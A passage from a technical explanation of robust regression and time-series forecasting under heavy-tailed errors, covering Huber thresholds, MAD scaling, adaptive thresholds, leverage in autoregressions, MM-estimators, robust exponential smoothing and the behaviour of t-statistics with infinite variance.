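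Setting δ on the wrong scale for the errors matters far more than fine-tuning it. Many programs use δ = 1 by default. If the data are counts and the errors have a standard deviation of 1,000, only about one error in 1,250 falls in the quadratic part of the loss, so the fit is almost identical to least absolute deviations (LAD). On daily stock returns, where errors are around 0.01, the same default gives least squares.

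### Estimating the scale

The standard deviation is a bad choice for s because outliers inflate it. The usual alternative is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the centre, multiplied by 1.4826. Half of all Gaussian errors are within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of their standard deviation. *Robust estimation and inference* recommends fitting LAD first, taking s from the median absolute residual, and then running the Huber fit with k = 1.345.

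For the seven numbers, the distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 90. Their median is 1, so s = 1.48 and δ = 1.345 × 1.48 ≈ 2.

| Scale estimate | δ | Forecast | δ if 100 becomes 1,000 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4826 × MAD | 2.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Standard deviation | 45.8 | 17.6 | 503 | 93.9 |

With the standard deviation, the threshold rises along with the outlier, and there is no longer any limit to the outlier's influence.

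The MAD needs about 2.7 times as much Gaussian data as the standard deviation to estimate scale with the same accuracy. This imprecision does little harm because efficiency changes slowly with k. The MAD fails more seriously when more than half the residuals are equal. If a product sells nothing on 60% of days, the residuals from a constant fit have a MAD of zero, which makes the threshold zero too. The forecaster then has to choose δ directly in units of sales.

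With k = 1.345 and this scale estimate, Huber loss handles moderately heavy tails better than LAD, but not extremely heavy ones. The table gives V for symmetric noise in a regression with well-behaved inputs.

| Noise | Least squares | LAD | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.00 | 1.85 | 1.59 |
| Cauchy | infinite | 2.47 | 3.51 |

Under Cauchy noise, Huber loss needs about 42% more data than LAD to reach the same accuracy, because many errors below the threshold are still large enough to be uninformative.

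### What skewed errors do to a fixed threshold

If the errors are skewed, a fixed threshold makes the forecast approach the Huber mean rather than the ordinary mean as the record grows. For the lognormal distribution used earlier, which has median 1 and mean 3.08, the MAD rule gives δ = 1.57 and a forecast of about 1.36, and a longer record doesn't close the gap to the mean.

As with LAD, skewed errors that are independent of the inputs bias only the constant in a Huber fit. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) compares a threshold of 1.345s with one chosen from the data under such errors. Both thresholds give estimates of the same slopes, but the paper does not treat the Huber constant as the constant of the conditional mean.

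The slopes are biased too if the spread of skewed errors depends on the inputs. Suppose expected sales are 10 + 2x, where x is the size of a promotion, from 1 to 10. The error is −x with probability 0.8 and 4x with probability 0.2, so it averages zero at every x. With δ = 1, the line that minimizes expected Huber loss is 10.25 + x. The more common outcomes lie 0.25 below this line, and their pull of 0.8 × 0.25 balances the pull of 0.2 × 1 from the outcomes above, which is capped by δ. The fit therefore estimates half the promotion's true effect on expected sales, and more data won't correct it.

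Zhou, Venkataramanan and Zou (2026), in *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity*, work out this bias for regressions with many inputs. The Huber coefficients centre on β + νγ, where β holds the true coefficients, γ describes how the inputs affect the spread of the errors, and ν is a number that depends on the errors and the threshold. ν is always zero for least squares, and it is also zero for Huber loss if the errors are symmetric or their spread is constant. In a simulation with 4,000 observations, 500 inputs and a threshold of 1.345, the estimates shifted visibly in the predicted direction, including one for an input whose true coefficient was zero.

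### Letting the threshold grow

Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, keep the conditional mean as the target and remove the bias by raising δ as data accumulate. They assume that the errors have mean zero given the inputs and a finite moment of order 1 + ε, so that v, the average of |error|^(1+ε), is finite. For ε up to 1 and a large enough δ, the bias in the coefficients is at most

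2v / (√λ·δ^ε)

where λ measures how much the inputs vary in the direction in which they vary least. For a constant forecast λ is 1, and with finite variance σ² the limit is 2σ²/δ. This is a worst case. For the lognormal example with δ = 100, it allows a bias of 1.6, whereas the actual bias is 0.07.

Raising δ reduces the bias but lets large errors add more random variation. A capped error has a variance of at most v·δ^(1−ε), so the random part of the estimation error is roughly √(v·δ^(1−ε)/n). Setting this equal to v/δ^ε gives, apart from constants and logarithms,

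δ = (v·n)^(1/(1+ε))

The resulting error shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)). When the variance is finite, ε = 1, so δ grows like √n and the error shrinks like 1/√n. Finite higher moments don't improve this rate.

The threshold δ must grow faster when the tails are heavier, because the bias falls more slowly as δ increases. With ε = 0.45, which suits Student's t with 1.5 degrees of freedom, δ grows like n^0.69. Using 100 times more data then divides the error by only about 4.2, compared with 10 when the variance is finite. Sun and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for every distribution with the same moment.

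This rate is no faster than that of least squares in an ordinary regression with infinite variance. The advantage is that the probability of a very large miss falls exponentially with the size of the miss, as it does for Catoni's estimator, rather than as a power of it. Zhou, Bose and colleagues (2017), in *A New Perspective on Robust M-Estimation*, drew 10,000 samples of 30 values from a Student's t distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom, which has finite variance. A normal approximation predicts that 27 of the 10,000 estimates will miss by more than three standard errors. The sample mean missed by that much 79 times and the adaptive Huber estimate 28 times.

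In *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2023) reach the faster √n rate with absolute, Huber and quantile losses even when the variance is infinite. The target is different, as in the earlier comparison of LAD with the sample mean, because for absolute loss they assume that the errors have a median of zero.

### The rule at 100 and 10,000 observations

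In practice ε is unknown. For their simulations, Sun and colleagues assume finite variance and use

δ = c·σ̂·√(n/ln n)

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the recorded values and cross-validation chooses c from 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With c = 1, the threshold is 4.7 standard deviations at n = 100 and 33 at n = 10,000. For the lognormal example, whose standard deviation is 8.97, this gives:

| Rule | δ, n = 100 | Target | δ, n = 10,000 | Target |
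|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.345 × 1.4826 × MAD | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| Growing threshold, c = 1 | 41.8 | 2.87 | 296 | 3.07 |

As the threshold grows, the value that Huber loss targets approaches the true mean of 3.08. These figures use the true standard deviation, and an estimate from 100 lognormal values could be far from it.

Using σ̂ also makes the rule protect poorly against recording errors. If one false value M is much larger than everything else, σ̂ is about M/√n and δ is about M/√(ln n). The cap is then about 46% of M at n = 100 and 33% at n = 10,000, so the false value's pull on the fit still grows in proportion to its size. For genuine infinite-variance noise, however, the growth of σ̂ helps, because it makes δ grow roughly like n^(1/α), close to the theoretically recommended rate.

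Sun and colleagues tested the method on a regression with 100 observations and five inputs. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true coefficients over 100 simulations.

| Noise | Least squares | Adaptive Huber |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.567 | 0.566 |
| Student's t, 1.5 degrees of freedom | 1.355 | 0.806 |
| Lognormal | 8.529 | 3.917 |

Huber loss does much better than least squares under heavy-tailed noise and no worse under Gaussian noise. But the errors were independent of the inputs, so a fixed threshold would have targeted the same slopes. The comparison therefore supports limiting the influence of large errors, but it doesn't show that the threshold needs to grow.

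### Dependent data and recent extensions

The theory of Sun and colleagues assumes independent observations. Fan, Guo and Jiang (2019), in *Adaptive Huber Regression on Markov-dependent Data*, let the inputs follow a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Dependence reduces the effective sample size to

n·(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the chain forgets its past. For inputs from a Gaussian one-lag autoregression, γ is the absolute value of the lag coefficient. At γ = 0.9, 10,000 observations are worth about 526, and replacing n in the numerator of the working rule lowers the threshold from 33 standard deviations to about 7.6.

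Fan and colleagues' result applies better to forecasting sales from past temperatures than from past sales. It requires the errors to be independent of one another given the whole chain of inputs, but in an autoregression the chain of past values determines the errors. It also requires inputs with a finite fourth moment, which an autoregression with a tail index below 4 doesn't have.

Xu, Guerrier and colleagues (2026), in *On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series*, cover series whose distribution changes over time, as long as dependence on the past fades exponentially. They estimate autocovariances, the averages of products of values at different times, which can be used to compute autoregressive coefficients. Capping the values doesn't make the time-series problem harder, because it never increases the measure of dependence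 used in their theory.

Other recent work tries to make the threshold easier to set. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) bases it on an estimate of the average absolute error, which is finite whenever α is above 1. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (Ding, Li and Xue, 2025) proves that large misses stay exponentially rare for neural networks fitted with any sufficiently large threshold, even when the variance is infinite. Earlier theory for such networks required finite variance and covered only a limited range of thresholds. A threshold that is somewhat too large therefore need not remove the protection, though it can still slow convergence.

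When a model has very many coefficients, Huber loss may not bring the error to zero at any threshold. Agiropoulos (2026), in *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy*, studies penalised regressions in which the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of observations and the noise has infinite variance. With a fixed penalty, the error grows without limit under squared loss, while under Huber, absolute and quantile loss it stays bounded but doesn't shrink to zero. Agiropoulos describes the safe losses as those that grow at least linearly, but this should be "at most linearly", since squared loss also grows at least linearly.

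### Choosing between the two rules

Xu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of robustness, matching the two rules. Fitting with a fixed threshold estimates the centre of the ordinary values when a few errors don't belong, while fitting with a growing threshold estimates the mean when rare, huge errors are a genuine part of the process.

| | Fixed multiple of scale | Growing threshold |
|---|---|---|
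| δ | 1.345 × 1.4826 × MAD | c·σ̂·√(n/ln n) |
| Target | Huber mean | Approaches the conditional mean |
| Symmetric errors needed to estimate the mean | Generally yes | No |
| Effect of one false record | Capped at a fixed size | Reduced, but still grows with the record |
| Typical use | Sensor faults, typing errors | Budgets, total demand, insurance claims |

If the errors are symmetric, both rules estimate the same centre and the fixed threshold is usually better. Sun and colleagues' estimator is as efficient as least squares in large samples, which they present as an advantage. But under Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom, it therefore needs about 89% more data than a Huber fit with k = 1.345 for the same precision.

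Data can also contain both false records and genuine skewed extremes. Neither rule handles this mixture, because a huge value looks the same whether it is false or genuine. The forecaster has to correct the false records using outside information, such as a maintenance log, before estimating the mean.

### Losses that grow more slowly than linearly

Under Huber loss, an error of a million has the same pull as one at the threshold. Redescending losses let the pull fall back towards zero. The best known is Tukey's biweight, whose score function is

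ψ(r) = r·(1 − (r/c)²)² for |r| ≤ c, and 0 beyond

With c = 4.685s, Tukey's biweight loss is 95% efficient under Gaussian noise, and observations more than c from the fit have no influence. The Welsch loss, which *Bayesian X-Learner* uses because its gradient is smooth, has ψ(r) = r·exp(−r²/(2c²)). An outlier's influence under this loss falls quickly towards zero as its residual grows, but never reaches it.

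Reducing the pull in this way can help a lot when the tails are very heavy. The maximum likelihood loss for Cauchy noise, ln(1 + r²), is also redescending and has V = 2. To match it on Cauchy noise, LAD needs about 23% more data and Huber loss with k = 1.345 needs about 76% more.

The cost is that the loss is no longer convex. For the seven numbers, c = 4.685 × 1.48 ≈ 6.9, and the result of reweighting depends on where it starts:

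- From the median, 10, the 100 gets no weight and the other six values balance, so the forecast stays at 10.
- From 100, the six ordinary values get no weight, and the forecast stays at 100.
- From the mean, 22.9, even the nearest value is 10.9 away. Every weight is zero and the algorithm can't take a step.

A real change of level causes a similar problem. If sales rise permanently from about 10 to about 100, a biweight fit that starts from the old level gives the new observations no weight until there are enough of them to change the starting fit or the scale estimate.

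Chen and colleagues also describe autoregressions fitted with |error|^p, where p is below 1, as suitable for impulsive noise. With p = 0.5, an error of 100 has a tenth of the pull of an error of 1. But very small errors have an enormous pull, so when a constant forecast equals one of the observations, any small move away from it increases the loss. For the seven numbers, this creates local minima at 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 100. The total loss is 14.3 at 10 and 56.9 at 100, but an algorithm that moves only downhill can stop at any of these minima.

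In a regression with |error|^p loss and 0 < p < 1, every line through two observations with different inputs is a local minimum, apart from special coincidences. One hundred observations with distinct inputs can therefore produce 4,950 local minima. The usual precaution with redescending losses is to start from a LAD or Huber fit and keep its scale estimate fixed. That isn't enough here, because a LAD line passes through two observations and is therefore a local minimum. The forecaster has to try many starting lines and keep the fit with the smallest total loss.

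## Handling extreme values in the inputs

Absolute, Huber and quantile losses all limit the pull ψ of a large error, but they don't limit the input that multiplies it. A data point with extreme inputs can therefore still have a large effect on the fit, which statisticians call leverage. Leverage is unavoidable in autoregressions because an outlier in one period becomes an input in the next.

### The LAD coefficient as a weighted median

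Take the one-lag model without a constant, yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ. LAD minimises Σ|yₜ − φyₜ₋₁|, and taking the input out of each term gives

Σ|yₜ₋₁|·|yₜ/yₜ₋₁ − φ|

*A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Least Absolute Deviation Regression* (Li and Arce, 2004) uses the same step for regression in general. The step shows that the LAD coefficient is a weighted median of the ratios yₜ/yₜ₋₁, with weights |yₜ₋₁|. This median is the first ratio at which the running total of the weights, added from the smallest ratio upwards, reaches half of their sum. Least squares takes a weighted mean of the same ratios, with weights yₜ₋₁².

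If the absolute value of one input A exceeds the sum of the absolute values of all the others, A has more than half of the total weight. The LAD coefficient then equals the ratio for A, regardless of the rest of the data.

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8 and a spike of 1,000 hits the fourth value.

- Innovation outlier: 5, 4, 3, 1000, 801, 640, 513
- Additive outlier: 5, 4, 3, 1000, 2, 2, 1

In the additive series, the 1,000 has 98% of the total weight, and the ratio that follows it is 2/1,000. LAD therefore estimates φ as 0.002, and least squares does no better, with 0.005. In the innovation series, the 1,000 has only 41% of the weight because the values after it are also large. The ratios that follow 1,000, 801 and 640 are 0.801, 0.799 and 0.802, and together they have over 99% of the weight. LAD gives 0.801 and least squares 0.802, so the real shock made both estimates very accurate.

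Huber loss doesn't help with the additive outlier. The observation after the spike can pull on the coefficient with a force of up to 1,000δ, while all the others together can pull with at most 16δ. The pulls balance only if the fit passes within 0.016δ of that observation, so the coefficient is again about 0.002 for any sensible threshold δ.

A longer record dilutes a single false value, but slowly. With Gaussian innovations of standard deviation 1 and φ = 0.8, the inputs have an average absolute value of about 1.33, so a spike of 1,000 has as much weight as about 750 ordinary observations. If 1% of all values are false, a longer record doesn't help. Once the false values are larger than about 130, they have more than half of the total weight in a record of any length, and the LAD estimate stays near zero.

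False values can also push the estimate upwards. If a sensor sticks and records 1,000 three times in a row, the three most heavily weighted ratios of a value to the one before it are 1, 1 and a number near zero. LAD then gives a coefficient of 1, as if the series were a random walk, and least squares gives about 0.67.

With a constant in the model, leverage depends on how far an input is from the other inputs rather than from zero. The constant also complicates the computation. Li and Arce show that alternating between a median for the constant and a weighted median for the slope can stop before reaching the minimum, so their algorithm instead searches along lines that pass through one of the observations.

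### Giving less weight to extreme inputs

The obvious remedy is to give observations with extreme inputs less weight. Shephard (2020), in *An estimator for predictive regression*, divides each observation's loss by the size of its inputs. In the one-lag model without a constant, the least-squares version becomes

φ̂ = Σ sign(yₜ₋₁)yₜ / Σ|yₜ₋₁|

which So and Shin proposed for autoregressions in 1999. The LAD version gives every ratio the same weight, so the estimate is the ordinary median of the ratios. For the two short series, where the true coefficient is 0.8, the estimates are:

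| Method | Innovation outlier | Additive outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.802 | 0.005 |
| LAD | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Rescaled least squares | 1.207 | 0.996 |
| Rescaled LAD | 0.801 | 0.775 |

Rescaled least squares fails on both series because it limits the effect of large inputs but not of large errors. The spike appears first as a target, where it adds its full 1,000 to the numerator, and then as an input. Only rescaled LAD limits both effects. The additive outlier distorts two of its six ratios, to 333 and 0.002, but their size doesn't affect the median.

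Shephard designed the least-squares version for a different problem, regressions on heavy-tailed financial predictors that contain no false records. Its advantage there is that it still estimates the conditional mean, and it converges as long as the outcome and the predictors have finite means.

When the model has a constant, Shephard divides by √(1 + (x − x̄)²) for a single input x with average x̄. Ordinary LAD software can fit the model if the user first divides the outcome, the input and the column of ones by this number. But the rule depends on the units. For daily stock returns written as decimals, even a 20% crash gives a divisor of 1.02, which provides almost no protection. It is safer to divide the inputs by a robust estimate of their scale first.

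Reducing the influence of extreme inputs makes estimates less precise when those inputs are genuine, because they are the most informative. In a regression with constant error variance, Shephard finds that rescaling multiplies the variance of the least-squares slope by E[x²]/(E|x|)², which is 1.57 for Gaussian inputs and 2 for Laplace inputs. The same ratio applies to LAD if the errors are independent of the inputs. With Gaussian inputs and errors, rescaled LAD therefore needs about 2.5 times as much data as least squares. In autoregressions with infinite variance, the loss of precision grows with the length of the record, but weighted LAD gains a normal limiting distribution in exchange.

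Shephard's estimators are bounded-influence estimators, also called generalised M-estimators, which date back to Mallows (1975) and Krasker and Welsch (1982). Mallows's weights depend only on the inputs. Krasker and Welsch limit the product of the error and the inputs, so an observation with extreme inputs loses less weight if it lies close to the fit.

All of these methods work on whole observations, and each false value spoils p + 1 of them, where p is the number of lags. This becomes a problem when p is large. If 1% of values are false, 98% of the observations are clean in a model with one lag, but only about 18% are clean in a model with 168 lags, like the one for Wikipedia page views.

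### Breakdown point and MM-estimators

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 50% for the median but practically zero for the mean, because a single corrupted value can move the mean by any amount. A LAD slope also has a breakdown point of practically zero if the inputs can be corrupted, no matter how well it withstands corrupted targets.

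MM-estimators, which Yohai introduced in 1987, combine a breakdown point of up to 50% with high efficiency under Gaussian noise. They use two losses that level off for large errors, such as Tukey's biweight:

1. For each candidate set of coefficients, compute the residuals rₜ and find the scale s that solves (1/n)·Σρ(rₜ/s) = b, where b is half the maximum of ρ. Choose the coefficients with the smallest s.
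2. Keep that s fixed and minimise Σρ₂(rₜ/s), where ρ₂ levels off further out than ρ. Start the search from the coefficients found in step 1.

Because ρ has a maximum, s stays finite as long as fewer than half of the residuals are huge. *Robust Forecasting of Non-Stationary Time Series* (Croux, Fried and colleagues, 2010) uses biweight losses with cutoffs of 1.55s and 3.88s, which give a 50% breakdown point and 90% efficiency.

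An MM-estimator can separate useful extreme inputs from harmful ones. At φ = 0.8, the observation after the additive outlier has an error of −798, far beyond the cutoff, so it has no influence on the estimate despite its input of 1,000. The observation after the innovation outlier has an error of only 1. If that is within the ordinary range, the observation keeps its full influence and its leverage improves the estimate.

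In an autoregression, however, the 50% refers to observations rather than values. In a one-lag model, each false value can spoil two observations, so false values can spoil half of the observations when they make up only a quarter of the series. The estimate can fail well before that. If the true coefficient φ is 0.5, an estimate of zero fits the observation after each additive outlier well and increases the ordinary errors by only about 15%. With enough outliers, zero gives a smaller loss than the true value.

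Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009), in *Robust estimation for ARMA models*, found that for any true coefficient φ, the worst-case MM-estimate is zero once the share of additive outliers exceeds a threshold that depends on φ. ARMA models extend autoregressions by adding past innovations as inputs. In a model with one past innovation and no past values, the threshold is zero, because a single outlier can affect every later residual.

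### Keeping an outlier out of later residuals

Muler and colleagues therefore change how the residuals are computed. In the one-lag model without a constant, they replace the previous value by a cleaned one:

aₜ = yₜ − φy*ₜ₋₁

y*ₜ = φy*ₜ₋₁ + σ·η(aₜ/σ)

Here σ is a robust estimate of the size of the innovations. The function η leaves errors of up to 2σ unchanged, then declines to zero between 2σ and 3σ. Ordinary values therefore stay as they are, while the model's own forecast replaces any value whose error is very large.

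In the additive series, the forecast for the fourth value is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the 1,000 has an error of 997.6. Replacing the 1,000 with the cleaned value of 2.4 makes the next forecast 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, so the recorded 2 has an error of only 0.08. The false value therefore distorts one residual instead of two. *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation* (2016) presents a later method, built on the same model, that also confines the effect of a single outlier to one innovation.

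A real shock has the opposite effect. After the innovation outlier, the cleaned series continues at about 2 while the recorded series continues at 801, 640 and 513, so one shock produces a run of huge residuals. To handle this, Muler and colleagues also compute an ordinary MM-fit and keep whichever fit has the smaller robust loss. They choose one fit for the entire series, so neither may work well if the series contains both kinds of outlier.

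The comparison used 500 simulated series of 200 values each, with φ = 0.5 and an additive outlier at every tenth value. The table gives each method's mean squared error in estimating φ. Estimating φ as zero every time would give an error of 0.25.

| Method | No outliers | Outliers of size 4 | Outliers of size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian maximum likelihood | 0.0036 | 0.103 | 0.189 |
| Ordinary MM | 0.0045 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
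| MM with bounded propagation | 0.0042 | 0.014 | 0.0048 |
| Filtered τ-estimate | 0.0054 | 0.011 | 0.0076 |
| Chen–Liu cleaning, strict cutoff | 0.0036 | 0.103 | 0.189 |
| Chen–Liu cleaning, cutoff of 3 | 0.0036 | 0.096 | 0.047 |

Outliers of size 4 distort the bounded-propagation estimate more than outliers of size 6, probably because they are harder to distinguish from ordinary values. The filtered τ-estimate, an older method that cleans the series in a similar way, performs about as well when there are outliers. When there are none, it loses about as much precision as if a third of the data had been thrown away. It is also slightly biased even in very long series without outliers, and no theory of its sampling errors exists.

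The bounded-propagation estimate is consistent for clean series even if the innovations have infinite variance. On clean Gaussian data at this sample size, its efficiency is 14–20% lower. Its loss function isn't convex, so the search needs a good starting point. To find one, Muler and colleagues try a grid of values when the model has up to three lag coefficients, but a grid becomes impractical for larger models.

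### Cleaning before fitting

The last two rows of the table use Chen and Liu's procedure, which fits the model by maximum likelihood, corrects observations whose residuals are too large, and refits. With the strict cutoff of about 3.5 standard errors, it did no better than maximum likelihood without cleaning. The outliers had inflated the estimated scale and pulled the coefficient towards zero, so none of them looked unusual. This effect, called masking, is most severe when many outliers have similar effects, as in this simulation. An isolated outlier is much easier to find.

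Cleaning the data can make a fit worse. Muler and colleagues fitted a two-lag autoregression to the yearly changes in a monthly Canadian series of telephone extensions, which has two very large values near its end. Without cleaning, maximum likelihood gave lag coefficients of 0.48 and −0.17, with a typical residual of 1.70. After Chen–Liu cleaning, the coefficients were 1.14 and −0.74, and the typical residual rose to 1.86. The bounded-propagation estimate gave coefficients of 0.42 and 0.36, with a typical residual of 1.24.

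### Robust exponential smoothing

Many businesses forecast by exponential smoothing, which keeps a running level and uses it as the forecast:

levelₜ = λyₜ + (1 − λ)·levelₜ₋₁

In simple exponential smoothing with λ = 0.3 and a level of 10, a false value of 1,000 raises the next forecast to 307, and the one after that is still above 200. Holt's method adds a trend and Holt–Winters adds a seasonal pattern, but extreme values distort their forecasts too.

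In *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010) replace yₜ with the forecast plus an error capped at two robust standard deviations. If that standard deviation is 1, the false value counts as 12 and the level rises only to 10.6. They also choose λ by minimising a robust measure of the forecast errors. When there are outliers, minimising squared errors makes λ too small, because a slow-moving level reacts less to them. In their simulations, outliers all on one side lowered the average λ for the level from 0.36 to 0.14 under the classical method, but only from 0.39 to 0.37 under the robust one.

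The simulations used 1,000 series of 100 values with a slowly changing trend. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecast for the next value, which was never an outlier.

| Noise | Classical | Cleaning by a 2-sigma rule | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.76 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| 5% outliers in both directions | 7.00 | 2.43 | 2.10 |
| 5% outliers, all positive | 32.26 | 10.34 | 2.21 |

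The 2-sigma rule fits a least-squares line to recent values and replaces any value more than two standard deviations from it. This helps, but outliers distort both the line and the standard deviation. The robust method increases mean squared error by about 6% when the noise is Gaussian.

Gelper and colleagues also report errors of 3,475 for the classical method and 2,639 for the robust one under Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom. That noise has a variance of only 3, so the simulated noise was probably much heavier-tailed than described. The ranking of the two methods may still be informative, but these numbers are weak evidence of how either performs under Student's t noise.

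In the telephone series, the two very large values came from a price promotion and fell just before the forecast period. Over the next five months, the mean squared forecast error was 2,423 for the classical method, 174 with the 2-sigma rule and 37 for the robust method.

The robust method's main weakness is that it adapts slowly to a lasting change of level, because it treats the first values after the change as outliers. Suppose sales jump permanently from 10 to 100, with λ = 0.3 and a robust standard deviation of 1. Simple exponential smoothing covers half the distance in two periods. The robust version takes about 18, because the update rule of Gelper and colleagues limits growth in the standard deviation, and therefore in the cap, to 14% per period.

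Croux and colleagues instead fit a local line to recent values by MM-estimation. They simulated a curved trend in which a random 10% of values were eight standard deviations too high, then averaged the squared forecast errors after removing the largest 20%. The average was 3.96 for least squares, 3.04 for Huber loss and 1.98 for the MM-estimator. Without outliers, the averages were 1.04, 1.16 and 1.09. The input is time, which has no extreme values, so leverage from false inputs doesn't explain the difference between Huber and MM. The outliers all pull the fit upward, and Huber loss limits each pull without removing it.

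Results are less clear on real data than in simulations. In *Automatic robust estimation for exponential smoothing*, Barrow, Kourentzes and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the smoothing parameters on real datasets. A smooth approximation of Huber loss did best overall and took little extra computing time. The loss affects only the choice of parameters, so an outlier still enters the level update at its full value. Barrow and colleagues also note that a robust method published by Crevits and Croux in 2016 handled simulated outliers well but did substantially worse on real series.

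### RobustTSF and recent inputs

Neural networks that forecast from a window of past values have the same problem. *RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied it with three kinds of false value: the true value plus a constant, the true value plus wide Gaussian noise, and a fixed value in place of a missing one.

They prove that for the constant and missing types, if the inputs are clean and fewer than half of the targets are false, training with absolute loss gives the same forecasts as training on clean data, whereas squared loss doesn't. The proof requires the losses against the true and false targets to add up to a constant, which for absolute loss happens only while the forecast lies between the two targets. The result also requires the inputs to determine the true target exactly. If the target has noise of its own, false values on one side shift the median, as in the earlier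 example where 10% of the errors became huge and positive.

False inputs matter mostly when they are recent. Cheng and colleagues trained a recurrent network with absolute loss on windows of 16 values, put false values in the front, middle or back of the training windows, and tested on clean data. The table shows the mean absolute error, in standard deviations of the series, at an anomaly rate of 20%.

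| Data and type of false value | Clean | Front (oldest) | Middle | Back (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, constant | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.219 |
| Electricity, missing | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.223 |
| Traffic, constant | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.236 |
| Traffic, missing | 0.194 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.251 |

RobustTSF, the method of Cheng and colleagues, estimates a smooth trend, discards training windows whose newest values are far from that trend, and trains on the rest with absolute loss. The next table shows the error after the last round of training. Cheng and colleagues also report the error from the best round, but they choose that round using the test data, which makes every method look more accurate than it would be in practice.

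| Training method | Electricity, clean | Electricity, 30% missing | Traffic, clean | Traffic, 30% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.205 | 0.354 | 0.199 | 0.451 |
| Absolute loss | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.202 | 0.307 |
| Detect, replace and retrain | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.193 | 0.281 |
| RobustTSF | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.185 | 0.250 |

With 30% missing values, switching from squared to absolute loss reduced the error more on both datasets than discarding windows did. On the clean data, absolute loss made little difference, while discarding windows still reduced the error. However, if a real shock is far from the trend, discarding windows removes the ones that show how the series responds to it. These tests can't measure that drawback because the added anomalies are all artificial.

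### A false value at forecast time

Robust fitting protects the coefficients from extreme values, but an extreme input can still distort the forecast. Even if φ is known to be exactly 0.8, a false last value of 1,000 gives a forecast of 800 for a series whose true value is near 2.

Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, trained RobustTSF on clean traffic data and corrupted 10% of the test points. Its mean absolute error rose from 0.193 to 0.258 with constant anomalies, 0.388 with missing values and 0.424 with Gaussian anomalies. Some of the increase may come from corrupted targets, which no method could forecast.

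The paper's own method, Co-TSFA, adds artificial disturbances during training. Some affect only the inputs, and others continue into the values to be forecast, so the network can learn when to react. For long disturbances that continued into the forecast period, Co-TSFA had an error of 0.206, compared with 0.865 for RobustTSF. But the test disturbances came from the same family of curves as the training ones, which favours Co-TSFA. On isolated Gaussian spikes, which it wasn't trained on, it did worse than RobustTSF, with an error of 0.512 at the 10% rate.

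For an autoregression, the cleaned value y* can replace the last observation in the forecast as well as in the fit. The forecast after the false 1,000 is then about 2, but it would also be about 2 after a real shock, when the next value will be around 800. If q is the probability that the value is false, the expected absolute error is about 800q if we keep the value and about 800(1 − q) if we replace it. Replacing it is therefore better only if it is more likely to be false than real. For squared loss, the best forecast is about 800(1 − q), which will be far from the outcome in either case unless q is close to 0 or 1. We have to estimate q from information outside the series, such as how often the sensor has failed before.

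## Standard errors, tests and forecast intervals

Least-squares software reports standard errors, t-statistics and R² with the coefficients, and an interval around each forecast. All of these are calculated from sums of squares. When α is below 2, a few extreme values dominate those sums, and most of the reported figures lose their usual meaning.

### The t-statistic

A t-statistic is the distance between an estimate and a hypothesised value, divided by the estimate's standard error. For a sample mean whose true value is zero, in large samples it is almost exactly

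t ≈ Σuₜ / √(Σuₜ²)

With finite variance, this ratio approaches a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 occur 5% of the time. With infinite variance, one error U can outweigh all the others. The numerator is then about U and the denominator about |U|, so the ratio is about 1 or −1. Logan, Mallows and colleagues (1973), in *Limit Distributions of Self-Normalized Sums*, derived the limiting distribution, whose density has peaks at −1 and 1. Kurz-Kim and Loretan add that these peaks are infinitely high when α is below 1.

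If k errors of equal size and the same sign dominate the sample, t is √k, so it takes at least four of them to pass 1.96. When the tails are symmetric and very heavy, the test therefore rejects a true hypothesis too rarely. Skewed errors can have the opposite effect. If the common errors are small and negative and the rare ones are huge and positive, most samples contain too few of the huge ones, and t can fall far below −1.96. Logan and colleagues found that the limiting density of t is symmetric between −1 and 1 even when the tails are unequal, so all the asymmetry is beyond ±1, where the test's cutoffs are.

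For a regression slope, the positions of the peaks in the distribution of t depend on the inputs. If one error dominates, t is about ±x/r, where x is the input for the observation with that error and r is the root mean square of all the inputs. The test result then depends mostly on which observation has the largest error.

A stationary autoregression is different again. In yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ, the sum Σyₜ₋₁² is approximately Σeₜ²/(1 − φ²). The innovations' sum of squares appears in both parts of the standard error and cancels, leaving

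standard error ≈ √((1 − φ²)/n)

for every α. The true error of φ̂ shrinks faster than 1/√n, so the usual interval for φ eventually becomes too wide. This takes a long time at α = 1.5, because the two rates are still similar at 100,000 observations.

### R² and tests for a change in variance

R² is the share of the squared variation in y that the model explains. With one input it is

R² = θ̂²Σxₜ² / (θ̂²Σxₜ² + Σûₜ²)

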